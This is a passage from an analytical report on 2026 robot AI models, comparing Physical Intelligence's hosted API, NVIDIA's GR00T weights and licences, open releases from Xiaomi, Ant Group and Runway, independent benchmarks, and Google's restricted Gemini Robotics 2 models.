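A customer of the Pi API records demonstrations on its own robot and uploads them, then fine-tunes a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The tuned model stays on those computers, and the robot connects to it over the internet. The customer watches where the robot fails, records more demonstrations of those situations and trains again.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes what early users did with the service. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, spent four days on this cycle before its robot could remove rough edges from spacers used in the robot itself. Actor, one of the companies that worked more closely with Physical Intelligence before the launch, has a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab.

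Another early user, Robot.com, already had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids working for about a dozen customers in June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report. Robot.com was developing a custom model for the robots with Physical Intelligence.

Most of the examples the company presented, from Japan to Switzerland and the United States, ran on its cloud computers. Some of the cloud users had trouble with their network connections. Li explains that to handle ordinary delays, the robot usually carries out one chunk of movements while the cloud computes the next, and the software joins the two smoothly.

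Suppose a chunk lasts one second and the cloud takes 0.2 seconds to return a new one. If the robot sends its camera images 0.8 seconds into the current chunk, the new movements arrive just in time. But they are based on images that are 0.2 seconds old, so they can't account for a hand that has entered the scene since. And if the connection fails for two seconds, the robot runs out of movements.

Software on the robot itself determines what happens next. An arm folding a towel can simply stop, but a loader with a raised bucket on a slope may need a more careful response. Whoever builds the installation has to plan for this, however good the cloud model is.

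Dexmal opened such a service in July 2026, before Physical Intelligence did. In October, Dream Labs, a San Francisco company, launched one that charges by operating time. Dream Labs also offers fine-tuning, which in its own simulated tests improved how well most, but not all, of the robots followed instructions.

The price of the Pi API is not yet clear. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), a Chinese industry article from 钛媒体 dated 24 October 2026, reports that the company had not published a price and that developers had to apply for access.

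### Why the company changed course

When Physical Intelligence released π0, it argued that building general robot models would take the whole robotics community. It noted that open language models had led to a burst of new research and products, and hoped that people would share larger robot datasets in return. It called the release an experiment and asked users to report their experiences by email or on GitHub, where it hosts the code.

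Physical Intelligence argues for the API mostly on grounds of convenience. A business that downloads π0.5 still has to find the computing power, prepare the data and run the training. The company thinks robotic surgery and warehouse automation are each hard enough to need an entire business, and that those businesses should not also have to solve the underlying AI problem. It also expects to improve its models by learning from how customers use them. It wanted feedback from the free release too, but the API provides much more, and customers don't have to email it.

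The argument about convenience is somewhat persuasive. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China can make real use of open tools for this kind of training. The figure is very rough, and the article is favorable to Dexmal, which sells an alternative. But if it is even close, an API could let more businesses use capable robots than free weights do, while leaving the developer with more control over the robots.

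Commercial pressure is a more likely reason than convenience for the company to have stopped publishing weights, since it could have offered the API and still published them. 钛媒体 describes companies that make robot models as having raised plenty of money and produced impressive demonstrations but struggled to sell anything. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said the company had no revenue yet and that the API had increased investors' interest. Free copies of the newest model would compete directly with the service those investors hope will make money.

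Customers may not keep paying for long. One entrepreneur told 钛媒体 that robot makers would pay to test their machines with the API, but continuing fees could make robots too expensive to use in China, where wages are low for many of the jobs they might do. An engineer warned that customers could be giving their most valuable recordings to a company that also serves their competitors.

### What the company can see, change and stop

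The change of policy gives Physical Intelligence much more control over how people use its models.

| | Downloaded π0 or π0.5 | Pi API |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company learns what users choose to report | The company receives the uploaded demonstrations and the inputs and outputs of the cloud model |
| Updates | Users decide whether to install a new version | The company can change the models on its own computers |
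| Cutting off | The company can't stop existing copies | The company can close an account, and the robot then receives no new movements |
| Fine-tuned weights | Users keep them | The company hosts them |

If Physical Intelligence found a dangerous fault in π0.5, it could publish corrected weights on openpi. Intel's users would then have to convert the new weights, Multiverse would have to compress them again, and each robot's owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning and install the result. With the API, Physical Intelligence could replace the faulty model itself.

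Fast updates can make earlier testing out of date, though. An integrator may have spent weeks testing a robot with one version of a model, and even a better version could move the arm along a path that nobody has checked. A fine-tuned model also depends on its base model, so replacing the base means tuning and testing again. A customer whose robot works near people would reasonably want advance notice of updates and the option to stay on the old version for a while.

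Monitoring also has gaps. The company might notice a worrying use from an unusual set of uploaded demonstrations, but it can't see a person behind the robot, out of the cameras' view, or know whether the customer has disconnected the emergency stop. Monitoring is also only useful if staff or software actually review the data.

Some of this control may not last. 钛媒体 reports that many factories and public bodies will not let their data leave their premises and want to run such models on their own computers. A developer that agrees to this has to rely on the customer's good faith, as it does with trusted testers who hold a copy of the weights.

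Customers also want to know who is responsible when a robot fails at its task. Besides logs and test scores, the people 钛媒体 interviewed want a provider that takes part in acceptance testing, can return a robot to an earlier version of the model, and pays compensation when things go wrong. 钛媒体 argues that without such commitments, customers can't write the provider's responsibility into a contract, even though the provider trained the model, hosts it and computes the robot's movements.

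## NVIDIA GR00T: the conditions attached to free weights

NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI chips, kept publishing the weights of its robot models after Physical Intelligence stopped. Its GR00T series is mainly for humanoids. For the first year, anyone could download the weights, but companies could not use them in products. In April 2026, N1.7 became the first version with a commercial licence.

### From N1 to GR00T 2

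| Model | Announced | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | March 2025 | Free to download | No |
| N1.5 | May 2025 | Free to download | No |
| N1.6 | September 2025 | Free to download | No |
| N1.7 | April 2026 | Free to download | Yes |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | Planned for December 2026 | No licence announced by 18 November |

NVIDIA had previewed a successor called GR00T N2 and expected to release it by the end of 2026. On 9 November it introduced GR00T 2, apparently the same project under a shorter name. GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts future camera images along with the robot's movements. The Chinese industry article *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reported that NVIDIA planned to publish the weights and code in December. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that the weights did not yet have a licence. On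 1 December NVIDIA again presented GR00T 2 as one of its open models.

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement, lists Foxconn, Siemens and the laundry robotics company Nexuni among the companies already testing GR00T 2. So in November trusted testers had the model while others had to wait, although NVIDIA already called it open.

### Human video as a substitute for robot data

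N1.7 has 3 billion weights and broadly the same design as π0. The main change from N1.6 was the training data. NVIDIA (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7* that N1.6 learned from a few thousand hours of people steering robots. For N1.7, it used 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their own hands, in settings from factories and shops to hospitals and homes.

That is about ten years of full-time work for one person. Cameras recorded what the workers saw, and hand tracking recorded how their fingers moved. The tracking matters because ordinary video doesn't include the movements a robot model has to learn to output.

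When NVIDIA increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion more than doubled. Human video is much easier to collect than robot data. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes real humanoid recordings as costly and slow to gather, whereas a person wearing a camera can record video while working.

Robot data is still needed alongside the video. Users of N1.7 can still fine-tune it on recordings from their own robots, and NVIDIA used more robot data for GR00T 2 than for N1.6. *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), gives the mixture as 402,730 hours of human video, 10,184 hours of people using handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of people steering robots.

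What has fallen sharply is the amount of data that each new task requires. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

The five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. Physical Intelligence estimated that π0 needed at least an hour of demonstrations, although for different tasks. 易 adds that the robot still needs some general movement data first, so that the model can adapt to its body. All these results come from NVIDIA's own experiments, and Antipov cautions that they don't show how reliable the model would be in an ordinary home.

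If the results hold up, a small company could build a capable robot with very little data of its own, but it would depend on someone else to collect the video. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of human video, about a quarter of the amount used to train GR00T 2. That is a large help to other developers but not enough to repeat the full training.

### Separate licences for code and weights

A GR00T download consists of code and weights, which can have different licences. Before N1.7 came out, park10, a developer who wanted to adapt GR00T for industrial robots, asked about the licences on NVIDIA's forum (*Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*). At the time, the code was under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that permits commercial use, and the weights were under the "NVIDIA License". NVIDIA's staff replied that the weights were for research only and that nobody should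 deploy them in a commercial product yet.

A company could therefore have used the code to train its own weights on its own data and sold the result, but it could not have sold a robot that ran NVIDIA's weights. The confusion is understandable because NVIDIA describes the weights as having "permissive licenses" on its research page for the first model, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*.

NVIDIA's staff called the restriction "a data issue, not a license choice", because the licences on some training data did not allow commercial use. A restriction on one dataset can therefore carry over to every robot that uses the finished model. N1.7's new training data may have solved the problem.

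### What the licences permit and require

*EARLY ACCESS*, NVIDIA's forum announcement of N1.7, offers a licence for production use but does not name it. NVIDIA has two similarly named licences for models that businesses may use, and their conditions differ, so a company has to check which one came with its copy of the weights.

NVIDIA last modified the older agreement, the Open Model License Agreement, in October 2025. It released the newer one, the Open Model Agreement, on 2 April 2026, two weeks before N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026). Apache 2.0 is a useful comparison because much of the newer agreement's wording seems to come from it.

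| | Open Model License (October 2025) | Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use and altered versions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removing safeguards | Ends the user's rights, unless the user substitutes a similar safeguard | No condition | No condition |
| Acceptable-use terms | Users must follow NVIDIA's separate Trustworthy AI terms | None | None |
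| Changes to the terms | NVIDIA may change them to comply with the law; users must accept or stop | None; the licence is irrevocable | None; the licence is irrevocable |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Developer's liability to the user | Excluded as far as the law allows | Excluded as far as the law allows | Excluded as far as the law allows |
| Claims by other people | User must cover NVIDIA | User must cover NVIDIA | User must cover contributors only for any warranty or support the user chooses to offer |

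Both NVIDIA licences also require users to obey trade law, including American export rules on who may receive a product and what they may do with it. Apart from this, the April agreement does not forbid any particular use of a robot. Although the licence is described as "irrevocable", a user loses it by suing anyone over a claim that the model infringes a copyright or patent.

The October condition on safeguards covers only those "contained in the Model", which includes the software and configuration files that NVIDIA supplies. A speed limit in an arm's controller comes from the robot maker, and a sensor that stops the arm when somebody approaches usually comes from the integrator. Switching off either would not break the condition.

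The condition applies to anyone who reduces a safeguard's effectiveness, and its wording does not require intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a user who did nothing reckless could lose the right to use the model without noticing.

NVIDIA dropped this condition from the April agreement and also gave up the power to change the terms later. If a new safety law required robot models to have some safeguard, NVIDIA could add that requirement to the October licence, and existing users would have to comply or stop using the models. It can't do the same for models it has already released under the April agreement.

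NVIDIA does not promise that the weights are fit for a particular job, and under both licences the user has to decide whether they are. The October version also makes users responsible for the model's outputs, which for a robot model means the movements of the arm. In practice, the integrator has to test the fine-tuned model on the robot itself, add protective equipment and decide how close people may come.

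### What a licence can do against someone who ignores it

If a company downloads weights under the October licence, removes a safeguard and puts the model in its robots, its rights under the licence end automatically, but the robots continue to work. To enforce the licence, NVIDIA would first have to find out about the breach, which is difficult with downloaded weights.

If NVIDIA did find out, it could sue for breach of contract or for copying the model without permission. It could also ask a hosting site to take down altered copies. The copying claim is uncertain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are produced by automated training. The contract claim is weaker against someone who got the file from a friend and never saw the terms. Both NVIDIA licences send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, and a judgment from there may be of little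 use against a workshop abroad.

Licences work much better on companies that could lose funding or sales by breaking them. A robot maker that wants investors or large customers will usually have to show that it has the right to use its software. This is probably why park10 asked before building anything, and why the research-only licence kept careful companies out of the market for a year. The licence would not have stopped somebody who wanted to use a robot to hurt people.

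### Why the disclaimer does not bind an injured person

Both NVIDIA licences exclude the company's liability "to You", meaning the person or business that accepted the licence. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the clause does not take away the rights of a visitor the robot hits. Whether the visitor can win a case against NVIDIA depends on negligence and product liability law where the accident happened.

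The clause on claims by other people therefore matters more to a small business. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a model under the April agreement to pack boxes, and the arm breaks a delivery driver's wrist. The driver sues both companies, and a court orders NVIDIA to pay $200,000. NVIDIA can then ask the integrator to repay it, because the integrator promised to cover any claim related to its use of the model. If the integrator has only $50,000, NVIDIA must pay the other $150,000 itself.

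The promise may not always be enforceable. Courts are often reluctant to let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the contract clearly allows it, and neither NVIDIA licence mentions NVIDIA's negligence in this clause. Still, the promise is a lot to accept in return for a free download, and Apache 2.0 requires no such promise for ordinary use. An integrator should at least check whether its insurance covers it.

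### Why a chip company gives models away

Unlike Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA can gain sales by giving its models away, because it mostly sells the computers used to train and run them. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes the company as supplying computing and software for other firms' products instead of selling finished robots.

NVIDIA presents its open models as a way for developers to skip the expensive initial training, but developers still need computers for everything afterwards. In the press release launching N1, NVIDIA also promoted the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for adapting the model to new robots and tasks. N1.7's list of supported hardware includes only NVIDIA products. A smaller version of GR00T 2 runs on a Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, inside a Unitree G1 humanoid.

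NVIDIA also supplies many of the other parts:

- Cosmos 3 is a world model that, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia expands open model families for agentic, physical and healthcare AI*, combines generating artificial scenes, reasoning about the physical world and simulating actions. Developers can use it to make training data when real recordings are too expensive. Build Fast with AI's *NVIDIA Cosmos 3 + Isaac GR00T Robot* (2026) dates its release to 31 May, and by October Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, was already presenting version 3.5.
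- SONIC is a whole-body controller for humanoids, which learned by copying recorded human motion.
- Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are simulation tools in which developers train and test robots before running them on real hardware. NVIDIA has connected both to Hugging Face's robotics software, along with N1.7.

Neither commercial licence requires users to buy NVIDIA hardware, and Intel's version of π0.5 shows that outsiders can move a free model to other chips. But a small company may not want to do that work when everything already runs on NVIDIA chips.

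The strategy seems to be attracting customers. Rojas lists ABB Robotics, KUKA and Universal Robots among the European robot makers building on NVIDIA's platform. Agile Robots, a Munich company, plans to sell a humanoid with GR00T and a Jetson Thor in early 2027, and intends to add Halos, NVIDIA's safety software. A hobbyist who downloads only the weights would have to find or build equivalent safety software.

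NVIDIA has a stronger reason than Physical Intelligence to keep publishing weights, so free robot models will probably continue to improve even if the companies that sell access keep their best models private. NVIDIA also has some reason to care about safety, since a serious accident could deter the factories it hopes to supply. But conditions that make a model harder to use could reduce its hardware sales, and its licences leave most of the cost of an individual accident with the user.

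## Xiaomi, Ant Group and Runway: how close free models come to closed ones

NVIDIA was still giving robot models away in 2026, and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, the payments company Ant Group, the Chinese robotics start-up X Square and the American video-generation company Runway also published weights that year. Xiaomi, Ant Group and Runway each reported that its model beat π0.5. But π0.5 is also free and dates from 2025, so these results don't show how close free models are to the best closed ones.

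### Six releases from four companies

Xiaomi (2026) introduced Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on 12 February. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) described a successor in July, and Xiaomi released that model on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

Ant Group works on robots through a subsidiary, Robbyant. Its researchers presented LingBot-VLA in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and LingBot-VLA 2.0 in *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). X Square's Wall-OSS-0.5, which followed an earlier free model, came out around the start of June.

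Runway announced Praxis-1, a world action model, in September (Runway, *Introducing Praxis-1*, 2026). It published the weights under Apache 2.0 on 11 November (Runway, *Praxis-1 Is Now Available*, 2026).

The last column of the table gives a company's reason for publishing where it stated one.

| Model | Size or backbone | Training data | Published | Not listed in the release | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
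| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion weights | About 200 million time steps of robot movement, from public datasets and Xiaomi's own recordings | Weights and code; fine-tuning code followed in April | Xiaomi's own recordings | – |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion weights | Over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, then about 10,000 hours mostly from robots | Weights; code for fine-tuning, running and testing | The handheld recordings | – |
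| LingBot-VLA | Built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | About 20,000 hours from nine types of robot | Weights, code and the demonstrations used for testing | The 20,000 hours | To enable harder tasks and better testing |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | A stronger backbone than the first version | 50,000 hours from 20 types of robot and 10,000 hours of human video | Weights and code | The 60,000 hours | – |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4 billion weights | Over a million recordings from more than 20 types of robot | Weights | – | – |
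| Praxis-1 | 27 billion weights | Large-scale general video, then robot movements | Weights; code for running and fine-tuning | The training data | American leadership in robotics; more control for hardware makers |

Xiaomi, Robbyant and Runway do not list their main training recordings among the things they released. Outsiders can fine-tune these models but can't repeat the training, and collecting similar data would take a large organisation. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings equal about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

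Xiaomi did most of that work without robots. People carried out tasks with handheld grippers in homes, shops, factories and offices while cameras recorded them. Xiaomi then used one of Alibaba's models to describe what changed in each short clip, and labelling the whole collection took about two weeks.

Runway thinks ordinary video can replace even more of the robot data. In one of its experiments, models first trained on web video placed an object an average of 16.1 cm from its target, compared with 16.0 cm for models first trained on video of robots steered by people. The two kinds of video were about equally useful, but an error of 16 cm is too large for most practical tasks.

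Before the public release, three companies tested Praxis-1 on their own robots, a stage Runway described as a check on safety as well as performance. One was Ultra, the order-packing company that had also used Physical Intelligence's closed π0.6. Another, Noble Machines, gave the model thirty minutes of plank-handling examples. The model then cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten, according to O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*.

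### LingBot-VLA on 100 tasks

Most developers test a robot model on a few tasks, but Robbyant used GM-100, a set of 100 tasks such as sorting blocks, packing eggs and taking a bowl out of a microwave.

For each task on each test robot, operators recorded 150 demonstrations and kept the best 130. The team then fine-tuned LingBot-VLA and three other free models on the same demonstrations with the same settings. Each model had 15 attempts at each task, on the same physical robot used for the demonstrations. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes, and it ended early after three failed steps in a row or a dangerous event such as a collision.

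Wu and colleagues give the number of test robots as four in some places and three in others. Their totals fit three:

- 3 robots × 100 tasks × 130 demonstrations = 39,000 demonstrations
- 3 robots × 100 tasks × 15 attempts × 5 models = 22,500 attempts

The five models are the three competitors and two versions of LingBot-VLA. Both totals match the paper, but they cover only three robots. Four would have needed 52,000 demonstrations and 30,000 attempts. The paper reports results for four, so the team probably added the fourth, a Leju humanoid, late and did not update every figure. The paper's average lead of 4.28 percentage points over π0.5 also matches only the three wheeled robots, and it falls to 3.9 points when the humanoid is included.

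| Test robot | WALL-OSS | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | LingBot-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot G1 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| AgileX | 2.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Galaxea R1Pro | 6.9% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 21.0% |
| Leju Kuavo 4 Pro | 3.3% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| Average | 3.9% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.9% |

These LingBot-VLA figures are for a version that also learned to estimate depth. The version without this training averaged 16.2% and did worse than π0.5 on the AgileX robot.

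On real robots, even the best model succeeded in only about one attempt in six, despite having 130 demonstrations of each task. In simulation, it succeeded in 88.6% of attempts at 50 other tasks in tidy scenes. An integrator who saw only the simulated score would badly underestimate how often a real robot might fail.

LingBot-VLA also had an advantage because all four test robots were among the nine types in its training data. Wu and colleagues attribute GR00T N1.6's good result on the Galaxea robot to the large amount of Galaxea data in its training. The same effect could explain much of LingBot-VLA's lead. GM-100 is also not fully independent of Robbyant, because the leader of the LingBot-VLA project co-wrote the paper that introduced it. However, Robbyant published the test demonstrations and promised to publish recordings of the attempts, which would let others check its results.

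### What more data bought

Robbyant trained versions of LingBot-VLA on different amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and tested them on 25 of the tasks. Success rose steadily with more data and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. The finished model also needed fewer demonstrations than π0.5 to learn each new task. On eight tasks, it did better with 80 demonstrations each than π0.5 did with 130.

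Xiaomi ran a similar experiment with the 5-billion-weight version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on four household jobs, such as putting shoes away. The rooms and objects were new to the model.

| Hours of handheld recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data raised success by 27 percentage points, while the last 10,000 raised it by only 6. A small laboratory could therefore get much of the benefit from a fairly modest collection, at least on jobs like these. Success also rose with model size, from 61% for the smallest version to 79% for the largest with the same 20,000 hours.

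LingBot-VLA 2.0 is a less encouraging case. It was trained on three times as much data as the first version, and Wu and colleagues compared the two on nine GM-100 tasks. Success rose from 30.0% to 34.4% on the AgileX robot and stayed at 15.6% on the Galaxea. The scores imply ten attempts per task, so the gain on the AgileX is four more successes in 90, and the new version's lead over π0.5 on that robot is only two. The new version did much worse on some tasks. On the Galaxea, the first version took the bowl out of the microwave every time, while the new one managed it three times out of ten. The team also changed the model's design, so it's hard to tell what effect the extra data had.

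The same team tested how well the new model handled small changes that an operator might make without much thought. A robot using the model had to put drinks and fruit into a refrigerator, and it succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts under familiar conditions. When the team moved the robot's starting position by up to 10 cm and gave it unfamiliar items, it succeeded twice. With π0.5, successes fell from seven to one.

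### How independent tests work

Developers' own tests give their models advantages that are hard to remove, so several groups have set up shared tests. RoboArena, RoboChallenge and RoboLab-120 each handle the problem differently.

**RoboArena** spreads the work across many laboratories, all using a Franka arm. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two models without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The organisers convert the results into Elo scores, like those of chess players. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins on the usual Elo scale is

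1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. Blind testing prevents favouritism, and developers can't choose easy tasks.

RoboArena's weakness is that it depends on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an article by a former organiser of a robotics competition at Meta, explains that some teams that signed up to compare models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. It treats this as a form of gaming the ranking. RoboArena now marks models with few comparisons.

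**RoboChallenge**, the test on which A1 came sixth, runs all entries on a shared set of physical robots. Developers connect their models to the robots over the internet, so a company can take part without handing over its weights. Developers also fine-tune their own entries, so the ranking partly depends on how well they do that.

**RoboLab-120** tests models in simulation. Yang, Dagli and colleagues argue in *RoboLab* that many simulated tests are too similar to models' training data, which makes high scores easy to get. Their 120 tasks, at three levels of difficulty, test whether a model can recognise objects, carry out actions such as stacking, and follow instructions about counting or position. Most models get ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in total.

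The large number of attempts matters because small tests give little evidence of which of two models is better. NVIDIA gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. Somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt with a real robot, so few laboratories can run that many. The former organiser's competition at Meta received about 60 entries and tested three of them in the real world.

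NVIDIA has an obvious conflict of interest because it both developed RoboLab-120 and competes in it. This doesn't seem to have helped its own GR00T N1.6, which ranks near the bottom. NVIDIA also reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab-120 as on RoboArena, which uses real robots.

### The ranking in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, RoboLab-120 listed 21 models. The leaderboard doesn't mark which are open, so the last column below is based on the developers' own releases.

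| Place in list | Model | Success | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | 86.0% | Unclear |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | Unclear |
| 3 | Lakeside | 51.0% | Unclear |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | Unclear |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | 46.2% | Yes |
| 6 | FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | Unclear |
| 11 | Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | Yes |
| 15 | π0.5 | 28.0% | Yes |
| 19 | GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | Yes |
| 20 | π0 | 5.0% | Yes |

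Free models have improved quickly on this test. Cosmos 3 Nano, released around the start of June, ranked first when NVIDIA added it, with π0.5 second. By December, Cosmos 3 Nano had fallen to eleventh and π0.5 to fifteenth. Praxis-1 succeeded more than nine times as often as π0, the best free model of early 2025.

Runway says Praxis-1 is better than every VLA with open weights. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA and scored higher, so the claim is true only if BiMind's weights are closed or it was added to the list later. Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action is also uncertain. Praxis-1 succeeded 555 times and FLUX 515 times in 1,200 attempts each, and chance alone could move each score by about three percentage points.

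AMP1's 40-point lead over Praxis-1 is far too large to be chance. The leaderboard classes AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI as "agentic" language models, which probably means that a general language model plans the task and calls other software to move the arm. If so, some of the fastest progress in robotics may come from systems other than the robot models that this ranking mostly compares, and controlling access to those robot models would do less to limit what robots can do.

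Free models need more memory as they grow, which makes them harder to run. Praxis-1 used about 70 GB in these tests, while π0.5 can run on a gaming graphics card. Runway lists smaller computers that can run Praxis-1, including NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, but π0.5 would still be much cheaper for a hobbyist to use.

### Why nobody can read a lag off these results

The lag between closed and free models is the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score on a test to when a free model matches that score. If a closed model first scored 60% in April and a free one did so in November, the lag would be seven months.

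The first date is usually missing for robots. The 21 models on RoboLab-120 don't include π0.6, π0.7 or any of Google's Gemini Robotics models. A company that sells access to a model has little to gain from a public test it might lose. The Pi API could change this if its terms of service allow customers to compare Physical Intelligence's latest models with free ones.

Xiaomi's model and π0.6 have each done better than π0.5, but the tasks, robots and measures were different, so the results don't show which of the two is better. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model and π0.5 on four new tasks, including packing a phone and refilling a printer, with an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 75% success for Xiaomi's model and 40% for π0.5. Weave's laundry robots did better with π0.6 than with π0.5.

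Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 74.5% of attempts on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. It scored 13.9% on the 42 simulated tasks in *RoboDojo* (2026), which also has 18 real ones. It led the models compared on both tests, but only the first score makes it look nearly ready for a kitchen. A closed model's 80% on its developer's own tasks could therefore reflect better or worse performance than either score.

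Fine-tuning also makes it hard to compare models fairly. Xiaomi tuned π0.5 with Physical Intelligence's official procedure but used its own procedure for its own model. Robbyant gave every model identical settings, but settings that suit one model can make another perform worse. There may be no completely fair method, and the best compromise is probably to let each developer tune its own model on the same demonstrations.

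The lag between open and closed models can be measured in one case, where OpenVLA overtook RT-2-X after about eight months. This is a single result from 2024 on fairly simple tasks, so it's a weak guide to 2026.

The Meta competition's former organiser concludes that no model leads on every leaderboard and that any company could still win. That seems right for the models submitted to those leaderboards. Closed models probably have an advantage in long commercial jobs such as folding laundry, because their developers can learn from customers' recordings. The advantage may be small for moving objects around a table, which most public tests measure.

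A company deciding whether to publish another model can judge the marginal risk better by running the new model, Praxis-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on the same robot than by estimating the lag.

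## Gemini Robotics 2: access for selected partners

Google kept the weights of RT-2 private in 2023, and it still does not publish the weights of its main robot models. On 30 July 2026, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released three Gemini Robotics 2 models. Any developer can use the model that plans a robot's work, but only companies Google has accepted can use the two that produce the robot's movements.

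### Three models with different access

The series began in March 2025, when *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a VLA that started from Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the July 2026 models:

| Model | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Watches video, plans the steps of a task and calls other software to carry them out | Any developer, through an API |
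| Gemini Robotics 2 | Produces movements for two-armed robots and whole humanoids | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Produces movements for two-armed robots, on the robot's own computer | Trusted testers |

"Early-access partner" and "trusted tester" mean much the same thing here, since in both cases a company applies and Google decides whether to give it access. Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer version of the main movement model, followed on 10 November (Parada, 2026).

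In one of Google's demonstrations, a humanoid puts a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. ER 2 ("ER" stands for "embodied reasoning") can direct a job like this. It receives the request and live video, then outputs text instructions for other software, such as "pick up the watering can". A VLA turns that instruction into movement while ER 2 monitors the video. If the can slips, ER 2 can send the instruction again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers choose which VLA and other tools ER 2 can call.

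Google published success rates for individual tasks, and Utomo (*Gemini Robotics 2*, 2026) found no comparable list from Google's competitors. The main movement model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. So even partners with access to one of the most advanced closed models don't get a reliable household robot.

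### Why the movement models are harder to get

Parada does not explain in the announcement why Google restricts the movement models more than ER 2, but several reasons are plausible. ER 2 outputs only text, so other software has to act on it before anything moves, whereas a bad output from a VLA goes to the motors unless another layer stops it. Robots also differ so much that Google can't know how a VLA will behave on someone else's robot. The restriction may also be commercial, since good movement models are scarcer than good planning models, which many companies can already buy.

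The restriction is less effective because ER 2 works with any VLA. A developer whom Google has turned away can use ER 2 with the free π0.5 to supply the subtasks missing from the π0.5 release.

Google relies on its terms of use to limit what people do with ER 2. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), rules out safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read strictly, this excludes most useful robots, since an arm that can carry a pan of soup can also spill it and scald someone. Utomo adds that users must notify identifiable people near the robot and get their consent, because the model processes video and audio of them.

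### Adapting to a new robot

Parada reports that On-Device 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. If each example lasted 30 seconds, 200 would take 100 minutes to record. The claim doesn't include a success rate, so it doesn't show how well the robot works afterwards.

The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), has more useful figures. It compares the new model with its predecessor on two robots that neither had been trained on before fine-tuning: the SO-101, a hobby arm, and a robot from the company Dexmate. The table gives success rates with the smallest and largest amounts of training data, measured in average hours per task.

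| Robot | Model | Least data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO-101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
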